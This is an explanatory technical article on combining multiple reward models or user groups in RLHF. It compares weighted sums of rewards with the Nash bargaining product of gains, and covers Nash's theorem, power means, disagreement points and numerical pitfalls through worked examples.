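# Combining reward models and user groups by multiplying their gains: the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

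## Why is adding up rewards a problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually have more than one score to work with. They may want answers that are both helpful and harmless, or they may have comparisons from several groups of users who want different things. The usual way to combine the scores is to add them. Another, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, is to multiply together the gains each side makes over a fixed starting point. The first argument for multiplying is that the result of adding depends on the units of the scores, and the human comparisons don't determine how large a unit of one score is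 relative to a unit of another.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, rate them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make highly rated responses more likely. The language model here is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reward model is usually also a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number.

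That number gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) to the training loss, where y_c is the response the person chose and y_r is the one they rejected.

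In the last step the policy π should earn a high average reward without straying far from the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before reward training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average over prompts of

(expected reward under π) − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical. The penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned in earlier training, and γ sets its strength. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/γ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response's reward exceeds another's by γ, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore becomes about 2.7 times what it was before.

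### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes none of its predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that, because people compare only responses to the same prompt, adding any function C(x) of the prompt to the reward does not affect the fit either. A score of 7 therefore carries no information without the score of another response to the same prompt.

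Adding C(x) to the rewards is harmless for a policy trained on their sum. The factor exp(C(x)/γ) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the rescaling. The average reward of every policy shifts by the same amount, the mean of C(x) over the prompts, so the same policy still has the largest sum. The zero point matters only when someone multiplies rewards.

The unit of reward is arbitrary too, though this is less obvious because a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of being preferred. That percentage depends on an assumption about noise. The model assumes that a person values each response at its reward plus a random error and picks the one with the larger total. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program that models choices, explains that multiplying every total by a positive constant, errors included, changes no choices, so the model needs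 a convention for the size of the errors. The logit model, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option form, sets the variance of each error at π²/6 (here π is the number), or about 1.6. The econometrics chapter *Multiple Choice* says that the scale of the fitted coefficients "has no interpretive meaning". Rewards are therefore measured relative to the noise in a person's choices. If two people care equally about the same things but one person's random errors are twice as large, that person's fitted rewards come out half as large.

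*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as β·Δ, leaving aside any default leaning towards one option. Δ is the gap in value that the person would see after full reflection, and β measures how much of that gap gets through to the choice. Comparisons reveal only the product, so β and Δ can't be separated. When β is the same for all comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and returns β times the true reward, but nothing in the data shows that the reward has been scaled. Suppose that for two user groups, one response is better than another by Δ = 1. Careful raters with β = 2 choose it 88% of the time, hurried raters with β = 0.5 choose it 62% of the time, and the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. Adding the fitted rewards therefore counts the careful group four times as much as the hurried one.

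It is harder to say how much real raters differ. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the true gap, β could be measured for each person, and it ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. The task tests eyesight and attention rather than preferences, and averages over large groups would presumably differ less than individuals do. But it shows that noise can vary a great deal between people who face the same question. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of expert judgements on mental healthcare, already allows for this in preference data by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with a separate slope for each annotator, anywhere between 0.5 and 2.

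Rewards for different objectives are even harder to compare. The size of a point of helpfulness depends on how noisy people's judgements of helpfulness are, while a point of harmlessness depends on the noise in a different kind of judgement. If raters find harmful answers easy to spot, the harmlessness rewards will be widely spread, regardless of how much harm matters in the case at hand. Other rewards, such as a readability formula or a length penalty, aren't learned from comparisons at all, and their units are whatever the designer chose.

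None of this causes much trouble with a single reward, because doubling it has the same effect as halving γ, which developers tune anyway. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly for later optimisation. When two rewards are added, a correct ranking under each is no longer enough.

### Adding, and a change of unit

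A developer could avoid having two rewards by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting one model. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that one model can fail to identify a compromise. If half of a population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1, every pair splits evenly in the pooled data. A single reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score, even though the middle one gives everyone ½ and each of the others gives half the people nothing. Zhong and colleagues instead learn one reward per party. A party is whoever or whatever a reward represents, such as a user group, a person or an objective like harmlessness.

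What remains is to combine the rewards, and *DVAO* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the usual solution:

r_sum = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_n·r_n,

with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the language model Kimi k1.5 as an instance, whose developers added a reward for length to the main reward with an explicit weight. Weights look like statements of importance, but they are exchange rates. If r_1 grows tenfold and w_1 shrinks tenfold in proportion to the other weights, the chosen policy stays the same. Equal weights express equal importance only if something outside the sum has already made the units comparable.

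Three policies, A, B and C, are enough to show the consequence. Let V_1 and V_2 be each policy's average rewards, meaning the expected scores of its responses under two parties' reward models.

| Policy | V_1 | V_2 | Sum | Sum after multiplying V_1 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | 68 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the original units, B has the largest sum, 14 against 10 for both A and C. If the first reward is measured in units a tenth the size, A has the largest sum, 100 against 68 for B and 10 for C. Neither party's preferences have changed, since the first party still ranks the policies A, B, C and still values B at six tenths of A. But choosing the policy with the largest sum now gives the second party an average reward of 0 instead of 8.

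A factor smaller than ten can also change the choice. If the first reward is multiplied by k, the sums for A, B and C are 10k, 6k + 8 and 10, so B wins only when k is between 1/3 and 2. Two raters at the ends of Xing's range would differ by a factor of six, which is enough to change the choice to A or C, depending on which rater the first reward represents.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting signal determines whether training raises or lowers each response's probability. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and this signal equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of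 the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little effect on training. Changing a reward's unit rescales its standard deviation by the same factor as its values, so the choice of unit affects how much influence each reward has.

Ichihara and colleagues mainly tested translation from English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores had the larger spread. When they trained a small Llama model on the plain sum of the two scores, its readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it wrote simple English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Two other base models,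 however, did better than their untrained versions by the same judge. Part of the problem was also that the readability score rewarded text in the wrong language, which changing the units would not fix. Still, standardising each reward before adding gave all three models better results with the judge than the plain sum did.

Units can distort the size of the training signal as well as its direction. GRPO divides the signal by the square root of the rewards' total variance and covariance. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards supplies about 91% of that total. The division leaves the rewards' relative weights unchanged, but the scale of that one reward largely determines how strongly the group of responses moves the policy.

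### The terms of a bargain

Bargaining theory treats the choice among A, B and C as picking one outcome for several parties. The feasible set consists of all combinations of average rewards that some available policy achieves. Here it contains more than three points, because a policy may also pick among A, B and C at random. Tossing a fair coin before each conversation to choose between A and B gives average rewards of (8, 4), halfway between (10, 0) and (6, 8). Other odds give other points on the straight line between these two points, and mixing all three policies fills in the triangle with corners A, B and C. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so random mixing makes the feasible set convex. It stays convex under a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, because the divergence of a mixture never exceeds the average of its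 parts' divergences.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. An even mixture of A and C yields (5, 5) and is not Pareto-optimal, because B gives both parties more. The Pareto-optimal outcomes are those on the edges A–B and B–C. Moving from B towards A, the second party loses two points for each point the first gains. Moving from B towards C, the first party loses three points for each point the second gains. These rates determine the limits 2 and 1/3 on the multiplier k. A small change of unit can have a large effect because the sum has its maximum at a corner, except in a tie. As k passes 2, the choice therefore jumps from B to A and skips every compromise on the edge between them.

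The disagreement point, d, is the combination of rewards from which each party measures its gain. Party i's gain is its average reward minus its value at the disagreement point, V_i − d_i. In bargaining between people, d is what each side gets if the talks fail. For language models someone has to choose it, and one option is the average rewards of the reference policy. With d = (0, 0), the gains in the example equal the rewards themselves, so B offers gains of 6 and 8. The point (0, 0) lies outside the triangle, but this is harmless because adding a policy with those average rewards would enlarge the feasible set without adding a Pareto-optimal outcome. A reward learned from comparisons also contains an arbitrary constant, which cancels in V_i − d_i if d comes from the same reward models and prompts.

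### Two ideas with Nash's name

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains. The parties, or a developer on their behalf, use it to choose one outcome for everybody. It is different from a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses a strategy separately and none can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another combination of strategies would, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

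Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a model of human preferences gives the probability that the first answer wins. Each policy maximizes its probability of winning minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy, and no rival can do better than an even score against it after penalties. The paper extends the game to more than two players, but the players are still competing policies.

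The motive for this approach is that preferences can be circular. People can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single reward can represent. Xing found some evidence of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is small, and it may come from combining different prompts and voters.

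A preference game of this kind uses probabilities of winning, so it has no reward units to reconcile, although erratic judges still pull those probabilities towards one half. It also needs no disagreement point or product of gains. Zhong and colleagues use both approaches separately in one paper. They use a Nash objective when each party has its own reward, and compute a solution directly from pairwise preferences when no reward can represent those preferences.

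## Why does multiplying gains make the units irrelevant?

For n parties, the Nash solution is the feasible outcome with the largest value of

(V_1 − d_1) × (V_2 − d_2) × … × (V_n − d_n)

among the outcomes at which every party gains something. The restriction to positive gains is necessary because two losses also multiply to a positive number. If a developer multiplies the first party's reward by a positive constant k, both V_1 and d_1 grow by that factor, and

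(k·V_1 − k·d_1) × (V_2 − d_2) × … × (V_n − d_n) = k × (V_1 − d_1) × (V_2 − d_2) × … × (V_n − d_n).

Multiplying one gain by k multiplies every policy's product by k, so the same policy still has the largest product. In a sum, k would multiply only one term, which could change which policy has the largest total. As before, an added constant cancels in each gain.

In the example with d = (0, 0), the products for A, B and C are 0, 48 and 0. Mixing B with either of the others lowers the product, so B is the Nash solution. When the first reward is ten times as large, the products are 0, 480 and 0, so B still has the largest product, although A now has the largest sum. If B is unavailable, the Nash solution is still a compromise, a fair coin toss between A and C, which gives (5, 5) and a product of 25. In the new units the same coin toss gives (50, 5) and is again the best mixture.

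### Nash's theorem

Ignoring units isn't enough to single out the product. A rule that always gave the first party its favourite policy would ignore them too. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one rule for two parties meets these four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: no feasible outcome is better for both parties than the chosen one.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties' gains leaves the feasible set unchanged, both parties get the same gain.
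- Scale and shift invariance: changing the unit or the zero of a party's reward doesn't change which policy the rule chooses.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

The theorem assumes that the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and that both parties can gain at once. Invariance follows from Nash's definition of utility as a number for how much a person wants something, and he did not list it as a separate axiom. A person's choices among gambles determine these numbers only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Nash set the zero at the outcome without cooperation, which left only the unit free. Later accounts, such as *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022), list invariance among the axioms and state the theorem for any number of parties.

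Nash illustrated the rule with two men, Bill and Jack, who barter small goods. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Nash remarks that the men's utility functions are "to be regarded as arbitrary", so the difference between 17 and 18 means nothing. Doubling Jack's numbers makes both sums 22, while the products become 120 and 112, so the first trade still has the larger product.

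### The proof

Exactly one outcome has the largest product of gains, because the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex. If we measure each reward from d and divide it by that party's gain at this outcome, the outcome moves to (1, 1). In the example, we divide the rewards by 6 and 8, so A becomes (1.67, 0), B becomes (1, 1) and C becomes (0, 1.25).

The line x + y = 2 passes through (1, 1), and no feasible outcome lies above it. To see why, suppose that one did, and write it as (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b greater than 0. Convexity makes every point on the straight line between it and (1, 1) feasible. A fraction t of the way along, the product is

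(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

When t is small, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product. The line x + y = 2 is called a supporting line because it touches the set and the whole set lies on one side of it. In the example, the coordinates of A, B and C add up to 1.67, 2 and 1.25, so the triangle touches the line only at B.

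The feasible set fits inside a large square that has one side on this line and is symmetric about the diagonal x = y. If everything in the square were available, symmetry would require equal gains and Pareto optimality would require the largest equal gains, which are (1, 1). The original set is smaller but also contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives makes (1, 1) the choice there too. Scale invariance then lets us convert back to the original units, where (1, 1) is B's (6, 8). Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. The same argument works for n parties, with x_1 + … + x_n = n in place of the line.

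Except when there are ties, maximizing the sum of gains meets every condition but scale invariance. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, regard scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives as the two conditions that distinguish Nash's solution from its rivals, and the others as innocuous. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that individual rationality, the requirement that each party gains from the agreement, can replace Pareto optimality.

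Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more controversial, and *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) notes how much discussion it has provoked. (It isn't the axiom of the same name in Arrow's voting theorem.) Nash defended it by arguing that two people who would agree on an outcome should also be willing to rule out others they wouldn't have picked. In the example, B is still the choice after A is removed. But removing A also lowers the most the first party could hope for from 10 to 6, which arguably should affect the choice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore replaces the axiom with a monotonicity condition.

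### The weights inside the product

After the rewards are divided by 6 and 8, B has both the largest product and the largest sum. This is true of every Nash solution, and logarithms show why. Because the logarithm rises whenever its argument does, the outcome with the largest product also has the largest value of

log(V_1 − d_1) + log(V_2 − d_2) + … + log(V_n − d_n).

The derivative of the i-th term with respect to V_i is 1/(V_i − d_i). Let V* be the Nash solution and V any other feasible outcome. A small step from V* towards V changes the sum of logarithms at the rate

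(V_1 − V_1*)/(V_1* − d_1) + … + (V_n − V_n*)/(V_n* − d_n).

Since V* is the maximum, this rate can't be positive. So V* also maximises a weighted sum of rewards in which party i's weight is 1/(V_i* − d_i).

In the example, the weights are 1/6 and 1/8. If the first reward is multiplied by ten, its weight becomes 1/60, which offsets the change of unit. With an ordinary weighted sum, the designer would have to know about the change and correct the weight by hand. When gains are multiplied instead, the solution determines the weights, and they generally change if the feasible set does.

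Each term in the rate is a proportional change in a party's gain, so the condition means that no available move from B has a positive total of proportional changes. This property is known as proportional fairness. Moving from B to A raises the first party's gain by 67% and lowers the second party's by 100%, a total of −33%. Moving from B to C lowers the first party's gain by 100% and raises the second party's by 25%, a total of −75%.

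During training, a party with a small gain receives a large weight, and the weight grows without limit as the gain approaches zero. Navon and colleagues applied the same idea to networks that learn several tasks at once. Their method treats the tasks as parties that bargain at each training step over how to change the network. A task's gain is its expected improvement from the change, and the disagreement point is no change. If the tasks' gradients (their directions of fastest improvement) are perpendicular, the method divides each gradient by its length and adds the results, so a task can't dominate by having large numbers in its loss.

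Navon and colleagues tested this on QM9, a dataset of molecular properties. A network trained on the plain sum of losses did 178% worse on average than separate networks for each property. One trained with the Nash method did 62% worse, and one trained with a simpler method that was also insensitive to the scale of the losses did 78% worse. Most of the improvement over the sum therefore seems to come from removing the units, and a smaller part from how the Nash method balances the tasks.

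### Between the sum and the minimum

The sum and the product belong to one family of rules, the power means. For positive gains x_1 to x_n, the power mean with parameter p is

((x_1^p + … + x_n^p)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the n-th root of the product, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes the smallest gain. A lower p gives more weight to whoever gains least. B's gains of 6 and 8 have a mean of 7 at p = 1, about 6.93 at p = 0 and 6 at p = −∞.

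Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on comparing the welfare of groups, derives the part of this family with p no greater than 1 from three requirements on a continuous ranking. Parties who are equally well off under two options must not affect how those options are ranked. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same constant must not change the ranking. Moving utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one, without changing the total or widening the gap, must never make an option rank lower.

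*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) lists independence of scale as a property of the whole family, but this holds only when every party's scale changes by the same factor. The product is the only member of the family that is independent of each party's separate unit. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) and Moulin explain that only the sum is independent of where each party sets its zero.

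The example shows how other rules in the family behave. The table gives the best outcome under each of four rules, with mixtures allowed. The last column converts the results back to the original units.

| Rule | Choice in the original units | Choice after multiplying V_1 by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |
| Power mean with p = ½ | (6, 8) | (8.33, 3.33) |
| Product (p = 0) | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
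| Minimum (p = −∞) | (6.67, 6.67) | (0.97, 9.68) |

A party that can choose how to report its rewards has a reason to exaggerate them under the sum, where larger numbers help it, and to understate them under the minimum, where larger numbers hurt it. Neither distortion works under the product, which Moulin counts as a considerable advantage, although a party can still benefit by raising the zero from which its gains are measured.

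Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. They propose computing a short list of policies that covers the whole range of p and letting people choose from it. In a public health application, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best possible value for every p up to 1. The list helps when people disagree about how much inequality to accept, but every value of p except 0 still requires comparable rewards, and the list doesn't make them comparable.

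### The product as a measure of welfare

Nash asked which outcome two bargainers should expect to agree on. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, arrived at the product by asking how a society should rank all its options. They assume an origin, an alternative that is among the worst states for every individual. Their example, quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), is the death of every member of the society. The society's welfare is then the product of its members' gains over the origin. They set out several criteria that a reasonable ranking should satisfy and prove that the product satisfies them.

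A comparison between two people shows how such requirements lead to the product. Suppose that a ranking ignores separate changes of unit, treats both people alike and places an outcome higher when both gain more. Suppose also that it places gains of (8, 2) above (4, 4). Halving the first person's numbers and doubling the second person's turns (8, 2) into (4, 4), and (4, 4) into (2, 8), so the ranking must also place (4, 4) above (2, 8). But equal treatment makes (2, 8) as good as (8, 2), so (4, 4) would have to be better than (8, 2), a contradiction. Supposing that (4, 4) is better leads to a contradiction in the same way. The two must therefore be equally good, and both have a product of 16. The argument works for any two pairs of gains with the same product.

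*Quantifying Inefficiency* contrasts this approach with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which assumes that society's preferences about gambles follow the same consistency rules as an individual's and respect improvements for its members. Only weighted sums of utilities meet these conditions, but the weights may be arbitrary. Nakamura and Kaneko's method requires an origin instead of weights.

The product also breaks one of Harsanyi's consistency rules. A and C both have a product of 0, yet a coin toss between them has a product of 25, so society would prefer the toss to either outcome. That is odd for a single, final decision, but it seems less odd for a language model that holds many conversations, because each group gets its preferred policy about half the time.

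### Exponents and duplicated rewards

A designer who wants some parties to count for more can give each gain an exponent and maximise

(V_1 − d_1)^(a_1) × … × (V_n − d_n)^(a_n).

Multiplying the first reward by k now multiplies the product by k^(a_1), which is still the same constant for every policy. The exponents can therefore express each party's importance without converting between units. At the solution, party i has weight a_i/(V_i − d_i). If each of two parties can gain only from its own favourite policy, the best mixture uses the two policies in proportion to the exponents. Unequal exponents violate only one of Nash's four conditions, symmetry.

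Moulin shows how exponents can arise from a head count. People in a fitness room share a radio with five stations, and each person likes exactly one. Maximising the sum keeps the most popular station on all the time. Maximising the minimum gives each station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. With the product, each person contributes a factor equal to their station's share of the time, so the share of a station with six fans is raised to the power 6. The best shares are then proportional to the numbers of fans. If some people enjoy their music ten times as much as others, their factors are ten times as large for every schedule, so the best shares don't change.

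Multiplying gains removes the influence of units, but the result still depends on which reward models the developer includes. Duplicate models add weight, just as additional fans of a station do. Including the same model twice gives its gain an exponent of 2. In the running example, counting the first reward twice moves the solution from (6, 8) to (6.67, 6.67), a policy that uses A in one conversation out of six and B in the rest. Two nearly identical models have nearly the same effect, so a developer who combines two similar models of helpfulness with one of harmlessness could shift the solution without noticing. Duplicates distort a plain sum too.

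If every user group has the same exponent, a member of a small group has more influence than a member of a large one. Making the exponents proportional to group size removes this difference. The designer has to decide whether the parties are groups or people, because this can't be determined from comparisons.

### Does the product ignore how much people care?

If a rule doesn't depend on units, it also doesn't depend on how much one party cares compared with another. Suppose one group of users wants short answers about medicines, while another needs warnings about dangerous drug combinations, which make the answers longer. Each of two available policies helps one group and gives the other no gain. The product is largest when the model uses each policy half the time, so half the answers omit the warning. This is true whether a missing warning leads to a headache or a death, because making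 the second group's stakes a thousand times larger has the same effect on the product as changing the unit of its reward. The axiom that makes the product attractive therefore also gives the trivial objective as much weight as the grave one.

Moulin gives two cases in which the product seems wrong because it ignores units even when they measure something comparable, such as lives or needs. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can help only one, he thinks nobody would hesitate to help the fullest, as the sum recommends. Under the product, the rescuer would draw lots, with each boat's chance proportional to the number of people on board. If the radio carries news from the listeners' home towns, and the news meets a need, he favours equal time for every town, as the minimum recommends. He prefers the product's shares when the utilities are tastes in music, which have no common scale.

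The solution depends on the relative strength of each party's own preferences, but not on how one party's points compare with another's. If the first party valued B at 1 instead of 6, and still valued A at 10, the solution would change from B to an even mixture of A and C.

The main reply is that the data never contained a comparison between one person's gains and another's. In the standard economic view, as Freixas and colleagues describe it, Sarah can say that a holiday in France is worth twice as much to her as one in Alaska, but nobody can say that she gains more from France than Piotr does. Raters' comparisons of a model's answers have the same limit. Since hurried raters end up with smaller fitted rewards, adding the rewards favours consistent raters, who may not be the people with the most at stake.

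This reply refutes the claim that the sum of fitted rewards measures intensity, but it doesn't show that intensity is unknowable or that ignoring it is neutral. A doctor, for example, knows that a fatal drug combination matters more than a long answer, whatever the preference data contain.

We can defend maximizing the sum only if we assume that the rewards are at least roughly on a common scale. This is plausible if they measure injuries or money, or if the random errors in different groups' judgements are about the same size on that scale. The product requires a different assumption, that every party has an equal claim to a proportional improvement, however much is at stake for it. Navon and colleagues call scale invariance the only "non-natural assumption" of the Nash solution in their setting, and defend it because a single task could otherwise dominate. That is a good reason when the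 parties are training tasks whose losses have arbitrary units, but when they are people, an equal claim is a moral judgement and needs a separate argument.

A developer can take a middle position by giving the warnings an exponent of 99 and brevity an exponent of 1, based on medical knowledge rather than preference data. But with only those two policies to mix, the model would still omit the warning in one answer out of a hundred. No finite exponent reduces that share to zero, so a developer who thinks the warning should never be missing has to impose it as a constraint.

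## What changes when the zero point moves?

Multiplying gains avoids the need for an arbitrary common unit, but it requires a zero point for each reward. So far the example has measured gains from d = (0, 0) without justification. A developer who multiplies the raw average rewards is also choosing a zero point, the zero of each reward model's scale, which is arbitrary because people's comparisons don't determine it.

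Suppose the developer retrains the first reward model, and the new model gives every response a score that is higher by c. It fits the comparisons exactly as well as the old one. The raw product is now (V_1 + c) × V_2. On the edge between B and C, where V_2 = 10 − V_1/3, this equals

(V_1 + c)(10 − V_1/3),

which is largest at V_1 = 15 − c/2. As long as c is below 18, that value is greater than 6 and lies beyond B's end of the edge, so the choice stays at B. At c = 20 the best outcome is (5, 8.33). From c = 30 on it is C, the policy a developer would choose by looking at the second reward alone. The first reward no longer counts, although the first party's preferences are the same as before.

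Raising the first party's disagreement value has the opposite effect. On the edge between A and B, V_2 = 20 − 2V_1, and the product (V_1 − d_1) × V_2 is largest at V_1 = (10 + d_1)/2. Raising d_1 to 5 moves the outcome from (6, 8) to (7.5, 5). Adding c to the first reward without changing d is the same as setting d_1 to −c, so one table covers both directions.

| d_1 (with d_2 = 0) | Nash solution |
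|---|---|
| −30 or lower | (0, 10), policy C |
| −20 | (5, 8.33) |
| −18 to 2 | (6, 8), policy B |
| 5 | (7.5, 5) |
| 9 | (9.5, 1) |

B is still chosen across a wide range of zero points because it is a corner of the feasible set. If the Pareto-optimal outcomes formed a smooth curve, almost any change in the zero point would change the policy at least slightly. Nash's shift invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the case in which d_1 and V_1 move by the same constant.

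### A higher disagreement value helps its holder

On both edges of the example, each extra point of d_1 raises V_1 by half a point. The size of the effect depends on the shape of the feasible set, but its direction doesn't. Raising d_1 shrinks the first party's gain, which increases its weight 1/(V_1 − d_1) and moves the solution in that party's favour.

A short proof works for any number of parties. Let V be the solution when the first party's disagreement value is d_1, and V′ the solution when it is some higher number d_1′, with the other disagreement values unchanged. Let P and P′ be the products of the other parties' gains at V and V′. If V_1 is no greater than d_1′, the first party is better off at V′, where it must get more than d_1′. Otherwise each solution has the largest product under its own disagreement value, so

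(V_1 − d_1) × P ≥ (V_1′ − d_1) × P′ and
(V_1′ − d_1′) × P′ ≥ (V_1 − d_1′) × P.

Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling P × P′ leaves (V_1′ − V_1)(d_1′ − d_1) ≥ 0. V_1′ can't be less than V_1 because d_1′ is greater than d_1.

With two parties, any such improvement makes the other worse off. With three or more, a party whose interests resemble the first party's may also benefit.

In a negotiation between people, the agreement should depend on each side's disagreement value, because someone with a good alternative can walk away. A user group whose reward model is used in training usually has no such alternative, and its disagreement value is whatever number the developer enters. If the first group persuades the developer to set its disagreement value to 5, the chosen policy uses A in three out of eight conversations instead of never, and the second group's average reward falls from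 8 to 5.

### A large constant turns the product into a sum

The first party dropped out of the example at c = 30 because the logarithm becomes nearly straight far from zero. For c much larger than V,

log(V + c) = log c + log(1 + V/c) ≈ log c + V/c.

The term log c is the same for every policy. If every reward has a large constant c_i, the policy with the largest product is therefore approximately the one with the largest

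V_1/c_1 + V_2/c_2 + … + V_n/c_n,

a weighted sum whose weights nobody chose. If only one reward has a large constant, its term becomes almost flat while the others keep their full logarithms, so that reward loses nearly all its influence.

The product responds to ratios, and adding a large constant to every value brings all the ratios close to 1. An informal note, *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011), gives the example of someone who values a bike at 8 and a book at 2. Adding 1,000 to both gives 1,008 and 1,002, so the bike no longer looks worth four books.

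Adding the same constant to both rewards before multiplying makes the solution depend on their units again. When the first reward is ten times as large, the policies A, B and C have average rewards of (100, 0), (60, 8) and (0, 10), and the product without a constant still selects B. B remains the solution for constants up to 5. As the constant increases from 5 to 25, the solution moves gradually from B to A, which has the largest sum, and from 25 on it is A. The solution is scale-invariant only if the constant added to a reward grows in proportion to that reward.

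This matters for a common programming habit. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so programmers often add a small positive number ε and maximise the sum of

log(V_i − d_i + ε).

Adding ε to every gain is the same as lowering every disagreement value by ε. With gains of 6 and 8, an ε of 0.01 does not change the choice of B. But suppose the rewards are measured in much larger units, so that the three policies score (0.04, 0), (0.024, 0.0032) and (0, 0.004). These are the previous paragraph's numbers divided by 2,500, so an ε of 0.01 corresponds to the constant of 25. The program now chooses A, which leaves the second party with nothing.

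When all parties can gain, maximizing the true product can't leave any party without a gain, because that would make the product zero. With ε, that party's weight is at most 1/ε, so a large enough improvement for another party can outweigh it. A single fixed ε, however small, also breaks scale invariance, but setting ε separately for each party, for example at 1% of the spread of its rewards, would preserve it.

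### Gains near and below zero

If d is set too high, no feasible policy gives both parties a gain, and the Nash solution doesn't exist. This happens at d = (7, 9), because a policy that gives the first party 7 gives the second at most 6. A program that multiplies the gains will still return an answer. B has gains of −1 and −1, whose product is 1. A coin toss between A and C yields (5, 5), with gains of −2 and −4, whose product is 8. The program would therefore rank the coin toss above B, even though B is better for both parties. Taking the logarithm of each gain exposes the error, because a negative number has no real logarithm. A developer can easily run into this problem by setting a separate target for each score without checking that a single policy can meet them all.

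Even when a solution exists, gains can be negative for part of a training run. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, train neural networks with several losses and measure each improvement from the loss at an earlier stage of training. They consider it cumbersome to keep every gain positive at every step, so they replace each gain g by

ε + (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κg)), with κ = 5.

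The second term, called softplus, is always positive and is close to g when g is large. At g = 0 it equals 0.139. Ignoring ε, gains of 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.165 and 0.195, so doubling the gain raises its factor in the product by only 18%. The method therefore behaves much like adding the gains near the disagreement point, and how near depends on the unit of the losses.

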